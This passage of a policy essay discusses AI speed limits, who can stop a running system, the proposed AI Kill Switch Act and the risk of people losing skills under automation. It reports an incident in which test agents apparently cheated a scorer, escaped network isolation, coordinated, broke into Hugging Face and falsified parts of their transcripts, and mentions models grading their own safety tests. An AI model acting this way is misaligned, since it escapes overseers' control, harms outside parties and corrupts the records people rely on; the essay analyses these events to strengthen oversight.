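All these checks take time, and a new model can start work on its successor before anyone has finished them. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of progress overall. The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a new frontier model to make future models more capable.

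Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He says the company may lengthen the wait. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

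The waiting period temporarily excludes a new model, but it covers the wrong work for protecting evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety work is exempt. If that includes testing, a new model could spend its first 14 days debugging and grading its own safety tests, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did. The exemption has a good reason, since the newest model may be the best at finding security holes. A company could keep most of that benefit while barring the model from working on tests of itself.

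Fourteen days is enough for some checks. In ten working days, one person could read about 960 records at five minutes each, which is enough to detect a 1% fault rate even if that person misses half the faults. Fourteen days is much less likely to be enough time to notice that a test is missing, design it, run it and act on the result.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that only six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins building its own successors, so the waits would add 84 days in total. Amodei's recommended range would add 360 to 540 days, a much more serious delay, although Häggström wants companies to stop altogether.

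### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Companies that propose their own regulation may shape it to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei's plan does nothing to restrain the regulators, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that same month, so it had a commercial reason to look responsible.

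The criticism that the proposals shut out newcomers applies to some of them more than others. A start-up that builds on existing models wouldn't have to wait, because the waiting period applies only to new models that advance the frontier. Audits and risk reports, however, could burden a smaller company trying to catch up. Acting alone also puts Anthropic at some disadvantage. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and late November.

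Le Pogam's point about regulators is harder to dismiss because Amodei would let an agency extend the waiting period. Laux's suggestions for human overseers would help. The agency could be required to give written reasons for each extension, and a court could review them.

Amodei argues that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Zvi agrees but doubts that a legal duty to publish risk reports would achieve much, because a company could write one report for the regulator and use another internally. Giving outsiders access to raw records would make that harder.

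Embedded evaluators could also check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days by comparing the date training ended with the logs of who used the new model and for what. The exemption for safety work would be harder to police, because a faster testing program that helps a safety team can also help the team building the next model.

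## Who can stop a running system, and what do they need?

Executives can postpone a release for a week while staff check the evidence. But a system that is already running and may be doing harm could do more harm while staff check, so someone has to be able to stop it before anyone fully understands the problem.

The best-documented case so far began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. In July 2026, some of the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack seems to have grown out of a search for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer.

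### From the first warning to the shutdown

OpenAI described its response in a technical report in August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers the other side.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents used a shared message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this, but the agents were still using such boards in June |
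| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity brought down a shared internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and revoked their credentials |
| July 6–7 | A rebuilt service came online | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 |
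| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| July 11–16 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the attackers' access and published a disclosure |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity | OpenAI began to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack | It stopped the test, cut network access and told Hugging Face |
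| July 23–29 | OpenAI reported the research model behind most of the attack, and its close relatives, shut down by July 23 | It stopped all training and use of that model on July 25, and found and shut down one more version on July 29 |

OpenAI stopped the test 23 days after its on-call staff advised against stopping it, and a week after the attack ended. Many agents' runs ended early on July 12, but METR could not establish why, so there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI deliberately stopped the agents during the attack.

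Some of the delay occurred because information didn't reach the right people. The staff who investigated on June 27 knew that agents were using a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize this when they dealt with the outage a week later. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

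Hugging Face noticed the attack first, but it didn't know whose agents they were and could only shut them out of its own systems. OpenAI could stop the agents but didn't know that they had attacked anyone. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection three days later, when they compared stolen credentials and Hugging Face reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. An AI company therefore needs an emergency contact that outsiders can reach, including on weekends, when much of this attack took place.

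METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so most of these dates rest on OpenAI's own account.

### How far did responders rely on AI?

A language model sorted Hugging Face's security alerts and helped flag the intrusion. AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The responders had first tried commercial models hosted by their developers, but the developers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines.

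Switching to GLM-5.2 also kept the system behind the attack out of the investigation. Hugging Face couldn't have planned this benefit, because it had not yet identified the model behind the attack. A commercial model might have been closely related to the attacking agents.

It is less clear what OpenAI's responders used in the first days. The company later had its models search its research systems for weaknesses. This can work well when a model finds a flaw, because staff can confirm it, but a report that nothing is wrong is much harder to check.

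METR's three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and six days on OpenAI's premises. They delegated much of the reading to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". They spent roughly $400,000 of free model credits, and OpenAI raised their usage limits, so OpenAI's models probably did at least some of this work. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Responders who rely on AI summaries of such transcripts could repeat the falsehoods, which is another reason to store raw records where agents can't change them.

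### What a stop decision needs

People should agree in advance on what will make them stop a system. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, which may be why the on-call staff let this one continue on June 27. A narrower trigger would have worked better, such as any contact between an agent and a computer outside its test.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave similar advice in its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), which it replaced in 2025. The guide recommended settling strategies for containing an attack beforehand, because this makes it much easier to decide whether to disconnect a system or shut it down. OpenAI is now writing triggers that depend on how serious the behaviour is, and it expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't conclusively rule out a problem within 30 minutes.

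Someone on duty must also be free to act on the trigger without asking permission. The NIST guide recommended that an organisation's policy spell out its response team's authority to disconnect equipment. OpenAI's on-call staff gave advice on June 27, but it is unclear who had the authority to end the test. The company has since allowed the people who receive severe alerts to end experiments. It also plans to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return, which suggests this was uncertain before.

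Each person's authority to stop a system should depend on what else would stop with it. An engineer on the night shift can reasonably halt any internal test, since that usually loses a day's work. Cutting off every customer could do serious harm, so that decision might need an executive, or a deputy if the executive doesn't answer within ten minutes.

People with the authority to stop a system also need to know where it is running. The version that OpenAI found on July 29 had gone unnoticed for six days after the company reported that all work with that family of models had ended. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests by type of agent or task. A company could also keep a list of every running copy and have staff check it against computing records, since a list maintained by the system itself might be incomplete.

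Responders need a communication channel that the system can't reach. By July 19, agents had administrator-level access to parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's account of its response doesn't mention a separate channel or any sign that agents read staff messages, so the incident doesn't show that the lack of a separate channel caused the delay. But responders who discover such access can't immediately tell how far it extends. The NIST guide advised teams to prepare several means of communication, including meeting in person and using paper. A company could keep a printed list of private phone numbers and agree on a room where responders will meet.

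An alarm can go unanswered because something blocks it or because the person it alerts is asleep. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that ends a test if the people it alerts don't respond within a short time. That safeguard still depends on something raising the alarm. For the riskiest tests, a company could have every run end after a few hours unless a person renews it. It would lose some good runs when people forgot, but a system could no longer keep running because a message was blocked.

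A stop is easier to order when users have a fallback. OpenAI did not need one in July, because the agents were in internal tests and the incident did not affect its products. If hospitals used the earlier version to sort urgent messages, the company in the release example might need other software or a manual procedure, and staff who could still do the work. Responders need a fallback too. Hugging Face found during an incident that commercial models would refuse to help, and it advises having a capable model ready to run on one's own computers before an incident begins.

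The rule for restarting a system needs as much care as the rule for stopping it. On July 7, OpenAI restarted its tests after repairing the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents found another. On July 19, agents using a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Repairing known flaws was not enough, so before a restart, responders should also understand what the agents were doing and look for anything they left. NIST's guide similarly treated recovery as confirming that systems work normally and fixing the weaknesses behind the incident.

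OpenAI adopted a stricter approach after July 20. It considers each kind of work separately, with monitoring and restrictions on network access, and it did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests to resume. A company could also bar the team waiting for a test's results from approving its restart alone. Companies should let many people stop a system but only a few restart it, because a mistaken restart can renew the harm.

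### False alarms and delay

Stopping a system on every alarm is expensive when most alarms are false. Suppose a company gets 100 alarms a year from its internal tests, two of them real, and needs six hours to investigate each alarm fully. Stopping a test costs $50,000 an hour in lost work. A real incident does either $5 million or $50 million of damage an hour until someone stops it. These numbers are invented.

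| Rule | Yearly cost at $5 million an hour | Yearly cost at $50 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running until the investigation ends | $60 million | $600 million |
| Stop at once on every alarm | $29 million | $29 million |
| Investigate for 30 minutes, then stop unless someone has cleared the alarm | $10 million | $55 million |

The third rule resembles OpenAI's. The figures assume that staff clear 80% of false alarms within half an hour. The other 20 or so each stop a test for five and a half hours and together cost about $5.4 million. The two real incidents each run for half an hour. A short wait costs the least when damage builds slowly, but nearly twice as much as stopping at once when damage builds ten times as fast.

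The table leaves out the costliest mistake, dismissing a real alarm. A dismissed incident that ran for another ten days at $5 million an hour would do $1.2 billion of damage. If checking in a hurry makes staff one percentage point more likely to dismiss a real alarm, the expected cost rises by $24 million a year, and stopping at once becomes cheaper than waiting half an hour. A company that allows a short wait should therefore make it hard to clear an alarm, perhaps by requiring a second person to agree.

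The same reasoning shows the value of a fallback. If stopping costs *C* an hour and a real incident does damage *D* an hour, it is worth stopping during an investigation when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds:

*C*/(*C* + *D*)

For the internal tests, with damage of $5 million an hour, the threshold is about 1%. For a customer service that costs $5 million an hour to interrupt, it is 50%, so the company would stop the service only if the alarm was more likely real than false. If a fallback took over nine tenths of the work, the cost of stopping would fall to $500,000 an hour and the threshold to about 9%. These thresholds assume that the harm can be measured adequately in money, which may not be true if lives are at risk.

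### The AI Kill Switch Act

Companies can adopt all these measures voluntarily. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require companies to have the technical ability to stop a model and let the federal government order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. To become law, the bill must pass both chambers of Congress and get the president's signature. It lapses if Congress hasn't passed it when the current term ends in early January 2027.

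The bill covers companies that offer a powerful AI system to outsiders, for example through a hosted service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill exempts organisations that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

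Each company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures. A company might first slow the model, reduce its computing power or disable one capability, then suspend it or shut it down. The department would have to weigh the risk of such steps disrupting critical infrastructure.

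The same list includes moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The bill only requires the department to consider this, so companies would not have to provide a fallback unless the department required one. An earlier version could also be a poor substitute if it had the same fault that led to the stop.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these had happened outside structured testing:

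- an AI system's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- a system concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms;
- people lost control of a system, for example because it changed its own safety restrictions or gained unauthorised access to its own weights.

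The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but the company would carry out the order. According to Anadolu Agency, the government would get neither its own switch nor direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify this by audit, inspection or similar means, to guard against a false confirmation from a system that was still running.

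A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but the request to the secretary would not suspend the order. Fines would reach $2 million a day for general violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is about fifteen times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers, but only about a seventh of the daily revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year from its models. The government could also go to court.

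Anadolu Agency notes that the bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it, because the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. But the attack arguably fell outside that exclusion. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that had broken into another company's systems were no longer in one. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test.

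Timing is a larger problem. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but this attack lasted about three days. The duty to be able to shut a model down would probably have been more useful in July than the government's power to order a shutdown. OpenAI stopped the test without an order within about a day of investigating the July 19 alert, but took longer to find every copy.

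### California's executive order

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more cautious measure, an executive order directing officials to report on whether California could require an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). He also asked them to consider requiring companies to host independent auditors and report incidents in which they lose control of a system. Five days later, he announced the experts who would help (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

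Newsom's order does not require a shutoff. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that officials and experts had until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down completely and promptly. The federal bill goes further than the order by specifying who could command a stop and what would happen if a company refused. But the order also covers early detection, which the federal bill largely leaves out. Auditors inside a company might notice a problem before it becomes an incident.

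### Arguments over a power to shut systems down

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the federal bill in time to end a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. He adds that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. Public weights create a similar gap. Nobody could have switched off Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 remotely, because Hugging Face was running it on its own machines.

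He worries mainly that a government able to shut down a system people use for information could use that power against speech it dislikes. *Reason* compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of such fears. The new bill's wording gives the objection some force, because it counts as a loss of control any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. OpenAI reports that all current leading models sometimes cheat at tasks to earn a reward, so an official could apply that definition to almost any of them. An order would have to be proportionate, but a company that thought it was disproportionate would have to obey it while contesting it.

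The government can already cause a shutdown by other means. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That broader shutdown supports Thierer's fear of unintended effects, but it is also a reason for companies to build the graduated controls before they need them.

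Businesses that depend on a model could lose it without much warning. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern, and the bill's duty to notify users "to the extent practicable" does little to address it. Large customers could contract with a second supplier, but they would need to check that its product didn't run on the same model.

In support of the bill, Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, and that the government needs clear authority to shut down dangerous ones. Moran argues that AI should keep advancing but that people must "keep the capability to control the technology we build". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no current law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

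Steinhauser's point is a good reason to require the ability to stop a system, even for someone who distrusts the government with the power to order a stop. Congress could require companies to build and test shutdown controls now, and reserve government orders for a narrower list of incidents, with a court review within days. The argument for letting the government order a stop at all is that a company might refuse to stop a profitable system, or might not believe the evidence against it. The July attack doesn't show whether that power is needed, since OpenAI stopped its agents once it knew what they had done.

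Testing the controls would also show which services depend on a model. A company could warn its customers, switch its assistant off for an hour on a quiet Sunday, and record what failed and how long staff took to restore the assistant.

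## Why keep people able to act without AI, and do they stay able?

A company that switches its assistant off for an hour will find out which services stop. Leaving it off for a month is much harder, because people then have to do its work. Keeping them able to do that work takes time and money, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

The most serious objection to keeping people independent of AI is that they will make worse decisions and lives will be lost. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial of breast screening in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual system of two readers, and cut the reading work by 44%. In another trial, which used written case descriptions, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Although the screening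 trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and written cases are much tidier than real patients, a hospital would still need a very good reason to refuse AI on principle.

Staying able to work without AI is a much smaller commitment than refusing to use it. Suppose a hospital's radiologists read 5% of scans without AI, for practice. If the women in that 5% got only the older kind of reading, the hospital would miss about 7 of the 140 extra cancers. It could avoid most of that loss by having the AI check each of those scans after the radiologist had recorded a verdict. The main sacrifice would then be the radiologists' time.

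### Correcting errors and holding authority

Finding an error does little good if nobody is able to correct it. Suppose engineers in the release example discover that the earlier version has been grading dangerous answers as safe. If nobody on the staff can still write or grade a test, they can either ask the same model to correct its own grading or stop testing.

There is a good case for keeping people able to work without an AI system if a single fault could affect every case at once. For example, an update could make the same software miss one kind of tumour in every hospital that uses it, and the system's excellent average over previous years would not help those patients. The case is weaker if errors are small and scattered, because people should not switch off a system that outperforms them over a few mistakes. The staff kept in reserve would then mostly sit idle, and the money could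 save more lives elsewhere.

Dependence on computers can also be deadly. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The attacks disabled ordinary hospital systems rather than AI, but staff had the same problem of working without tools they used every day.

A second AI system might take over more cheaply than people could. But it might have the same fault, and someone would have to judge which system was right. So the need to correct errors justifies keeping enough people to recognise a fault and run a reduced service, but not enough to do all the work.

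Whether AI should have the authority to decide is a separate question from whether it decides accurately. In a November 25, 2026 post reprinted by NDTV Profit, Amodei wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides better or faster than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should reject autocracy even if it is true, and he rejects government by AI for the same reason.

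This argument does little to keep AI out of reading scans, because a patient with a tumour gains nothing from a misdiagnosis by someone with a proper mandate. The argument matters more where people disagree about what a good result is, such as how many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis, or how much risk the public should bear so that a company can sell a more capable model. An AI system can estimate the consequences of each answer, but more accurate estimates don't settle which consequences people should accept.

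The argument also counts against the five executives, since nobody elected them. Excluding a model from their vote doesn't give them a mandate to expose the public to danger, though a law or a regulator's approval might.

People can also keep formal authority but lose the ability to use it well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagine politicians who still vote on legislation but rely on AI systems to tell them what to pass, how to write it and what existing law means. To reject a bill for a good reason, those politicians would need some way of understanding it without the system that drafted it.

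### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens to institutions once they can run without people. They argue that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with human interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a government that relies on human soldiers and police has to avoid orders they would refuse.

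If AI systems do most of the work, governments can collect taxes from AI companies and automate much of their police and armed forces. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Each company and government hands over more work to AI because its rivals are doing the same, so this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power.

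They also doubt that one institution can easily repair the damage in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs. Those people can buy food again, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people become richer while losing influence over the economy and the state, and a harsher one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. The reply about saving lives looks strong against the milder outcome, since people might well be healthier than they are today. But nothing would secure those benefits if the institutions providing them changed course.

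The same reply could also help drive the process. Any hospital or army that keeps people in jobs AI does better can expect critics to accuse it of causing avoidable deaths. Each decision to automate may then look justified, even if few people would choose the combined result.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so established institutions may survive a change in where the state's money comes from. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose power, observes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted in the meantime. A serious accident or a political backlash could interrupt that progress. The interruption would do more good if people could still run the institutions they had regained control of.

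Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries that hold back may fall behind. They say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

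Training a few people for emergencies wouldn't do much about gradual disempowerment either. An AI company that keeps ten engineers able to run its tests by hand depends on the wider public no more than it did before. Gradual disempowerment is an argument for keeping large numbers of people in ordinary, necessary jobs, which would be far more expensive than training a few. It is also the most speculative of these arguments, so a company deciding how to test its own models can give it little weight.

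### A right to refuse

A patient may have the right to decline an AI reading of a scan, but if the hospital's radiologists can no longer read scans alone, declining means going without a diagnosis. The GDPR's right to ask for human intervention has the same weakness when the person who intervenes can only consult the software again. Executives can veto a release, but if they distrust the earlier version's tests and nobody can run others, they can only wait.

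Refusing AI may harm the person who refuses. Patients already have the right to take that kind of risk, since a competent adult can decline life-saving treatment. The right to refuse is much weaker when other people bear the risk. For example, an airline captain who distrusts a collision warning system should not switch it off with passengers aboard.

A right to refuse AI also does not settle how good the alternative must be or who should pay for it. If one patient in a thousand declines AI, a region could keep a single clinic where doctors work without it. Requiring every hospital to keep a full unassisted service would take money from the care of the other 999 patients.

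### The dispute over handover

A handover is a lasting transfer of decision-making authority from people to AI systems. In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone was planning one. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on November 25 that executives outside Anthropic were objecting to a view common inside it. According to Yeni Şafak's account of the article, some employees associated with Amodei had come to agree that people will, and should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

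Amodei's post appeared the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He distinguished governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program from start to finish. He thought automating such tasks would save many lives, but he favoured possible limits where AI builds the next AI or where jobs disappear too quickly. He also wanted caution in using AI for alignment research, because people may be unable to trust the results. Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models by itself without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

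*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, pointed out that Amodei's post left out some of his earlier remarks. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, he had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would become leaders and give people orders. Neither remark proves that he favours a handover, since the first could refer to tasks such as surgery and the second was a prediction. Zvi found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a contrary view was a slide in a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which was not Amodei's own statement and which Zvi doubted the company had fully approved.

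The line between governing and doing tasks is less clear inside an AI company. Grading test answers is a task, but in the release example, thirty wrong grades could determine whether the public gets a dangerous model. It helps to ask whether people could take the task back. A company can delegate its grading for years without giving up authority if its staff could resume the work next week, but if they would need two years to relearn it, they would struggle to use their formal power to dismiss the grader.

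Other executives opposed a handover more bluntly. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that people should not accept one. Earlier that month, Altman had said that offering to cure cancer in exchange for people's control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei replied that some chief executives repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate the same tasks as other companies' products.

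All of them compete for customers and political favour, so none is a neutral source on what the others believe. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, told Axios that handover was a "silent consensus" and an extremely common view in AI safety circles, though he added that many who hold the view don't think it is good. The alignment researcher Jan Leike denied that there was such a consensus.

Zvi's criticism applies to every company. He argues that most AI leaders know a handover is unwanted but have no better idea, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope someone will work out the rest. He considers every alternative to a handover worse, except not building superintelligent AI.

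The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested that people use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and keep the trustworthy ones far enough ahead to contain the rest. According to Zvi, this would require a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Officials might then notice a handover under way, though the reports wouldn't prevent one.

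An Anthropic employee quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) believed the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If so, a handover now would give authority to systems that their developers don't know how to make trustworthy. A company can keep people in charge of its own testing without solving that problem, provided its staff keep the necessary skills.

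### The hardest work and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why those skills are likely to fade. In the industrial plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers automate whatever they can, which leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that hardly ever goes wrong, and they lose the skill to take over because they no longer use it.

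The operator who takes over also has a harder job than the machine was doing. Something unusual has happened, there may be little time, and the operator has to work out the state of the plant before acting. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

She also warned that the first generation of operators can be misleading, because they learned the work by hand before the machines arrived and their successors will not have that experience. An AI company could easily be misled in the same way today. Its senior engineers wrote tests for years without a model's help, so an emergency exercise might go well now and badly after they retire.

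Air France Flight 447 resembled the situation Bainbridge described. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there.

Experiments suggest that some flying skills last much better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next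 and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and manual control skills can also fade. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a simulated landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their precision better than long experience did.

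Checking an AI system's work relies mostly on the kind of mental skills that Casner's pilots had trouble with. An engineer who has spent two years approving a model's tests can probably still type a program, but may have trouble noticing that a whole category of test is missing, much as the pilots had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

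The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that may become cancerous, such as adenomas. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They looked only at examinations performed without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

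That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study was observational. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without a group of similar doctors who never received the software, so other changes between the periods, such as busier clinics or healthier patients, could have contributed. After the software arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, so doctors are less likely to have saved it for difficult cases. But this did not ensure that patients examined before and after the software arrived were comparable. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

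A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

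| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. Six of the 13 doctors did worse in the last period than in the first, five did better and two stayed about the same. The trial could have missed a moderate effect, partly because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Those doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

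The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear over time once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its software in an orderly way. But if the software failed suddenly, the doctors would have used it recently, as the Polish doctors had, and their patients couldn't wait for any lost skill to return.

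AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared six doctors who had trained with or without AI. Those who had trained with it later scored better on quality measures when they worked on their own. With only six doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain this, but the result is a reason not to assume that every use of AI weakens the user's skills.

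### Learning with an assistant

People who never learned a skill can't rely on it when they have to work without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI assistance affects learning by having 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

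The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, and they learned less. Shen and Tamkin carried out the study at Anthropic, whose summary gives average quiz scores of 50% for this group and 67% for those who worked alone. (The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Those who worked alone had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them this skill. Losing it is unfortunate because people need it most for checking what a model has written.

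How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
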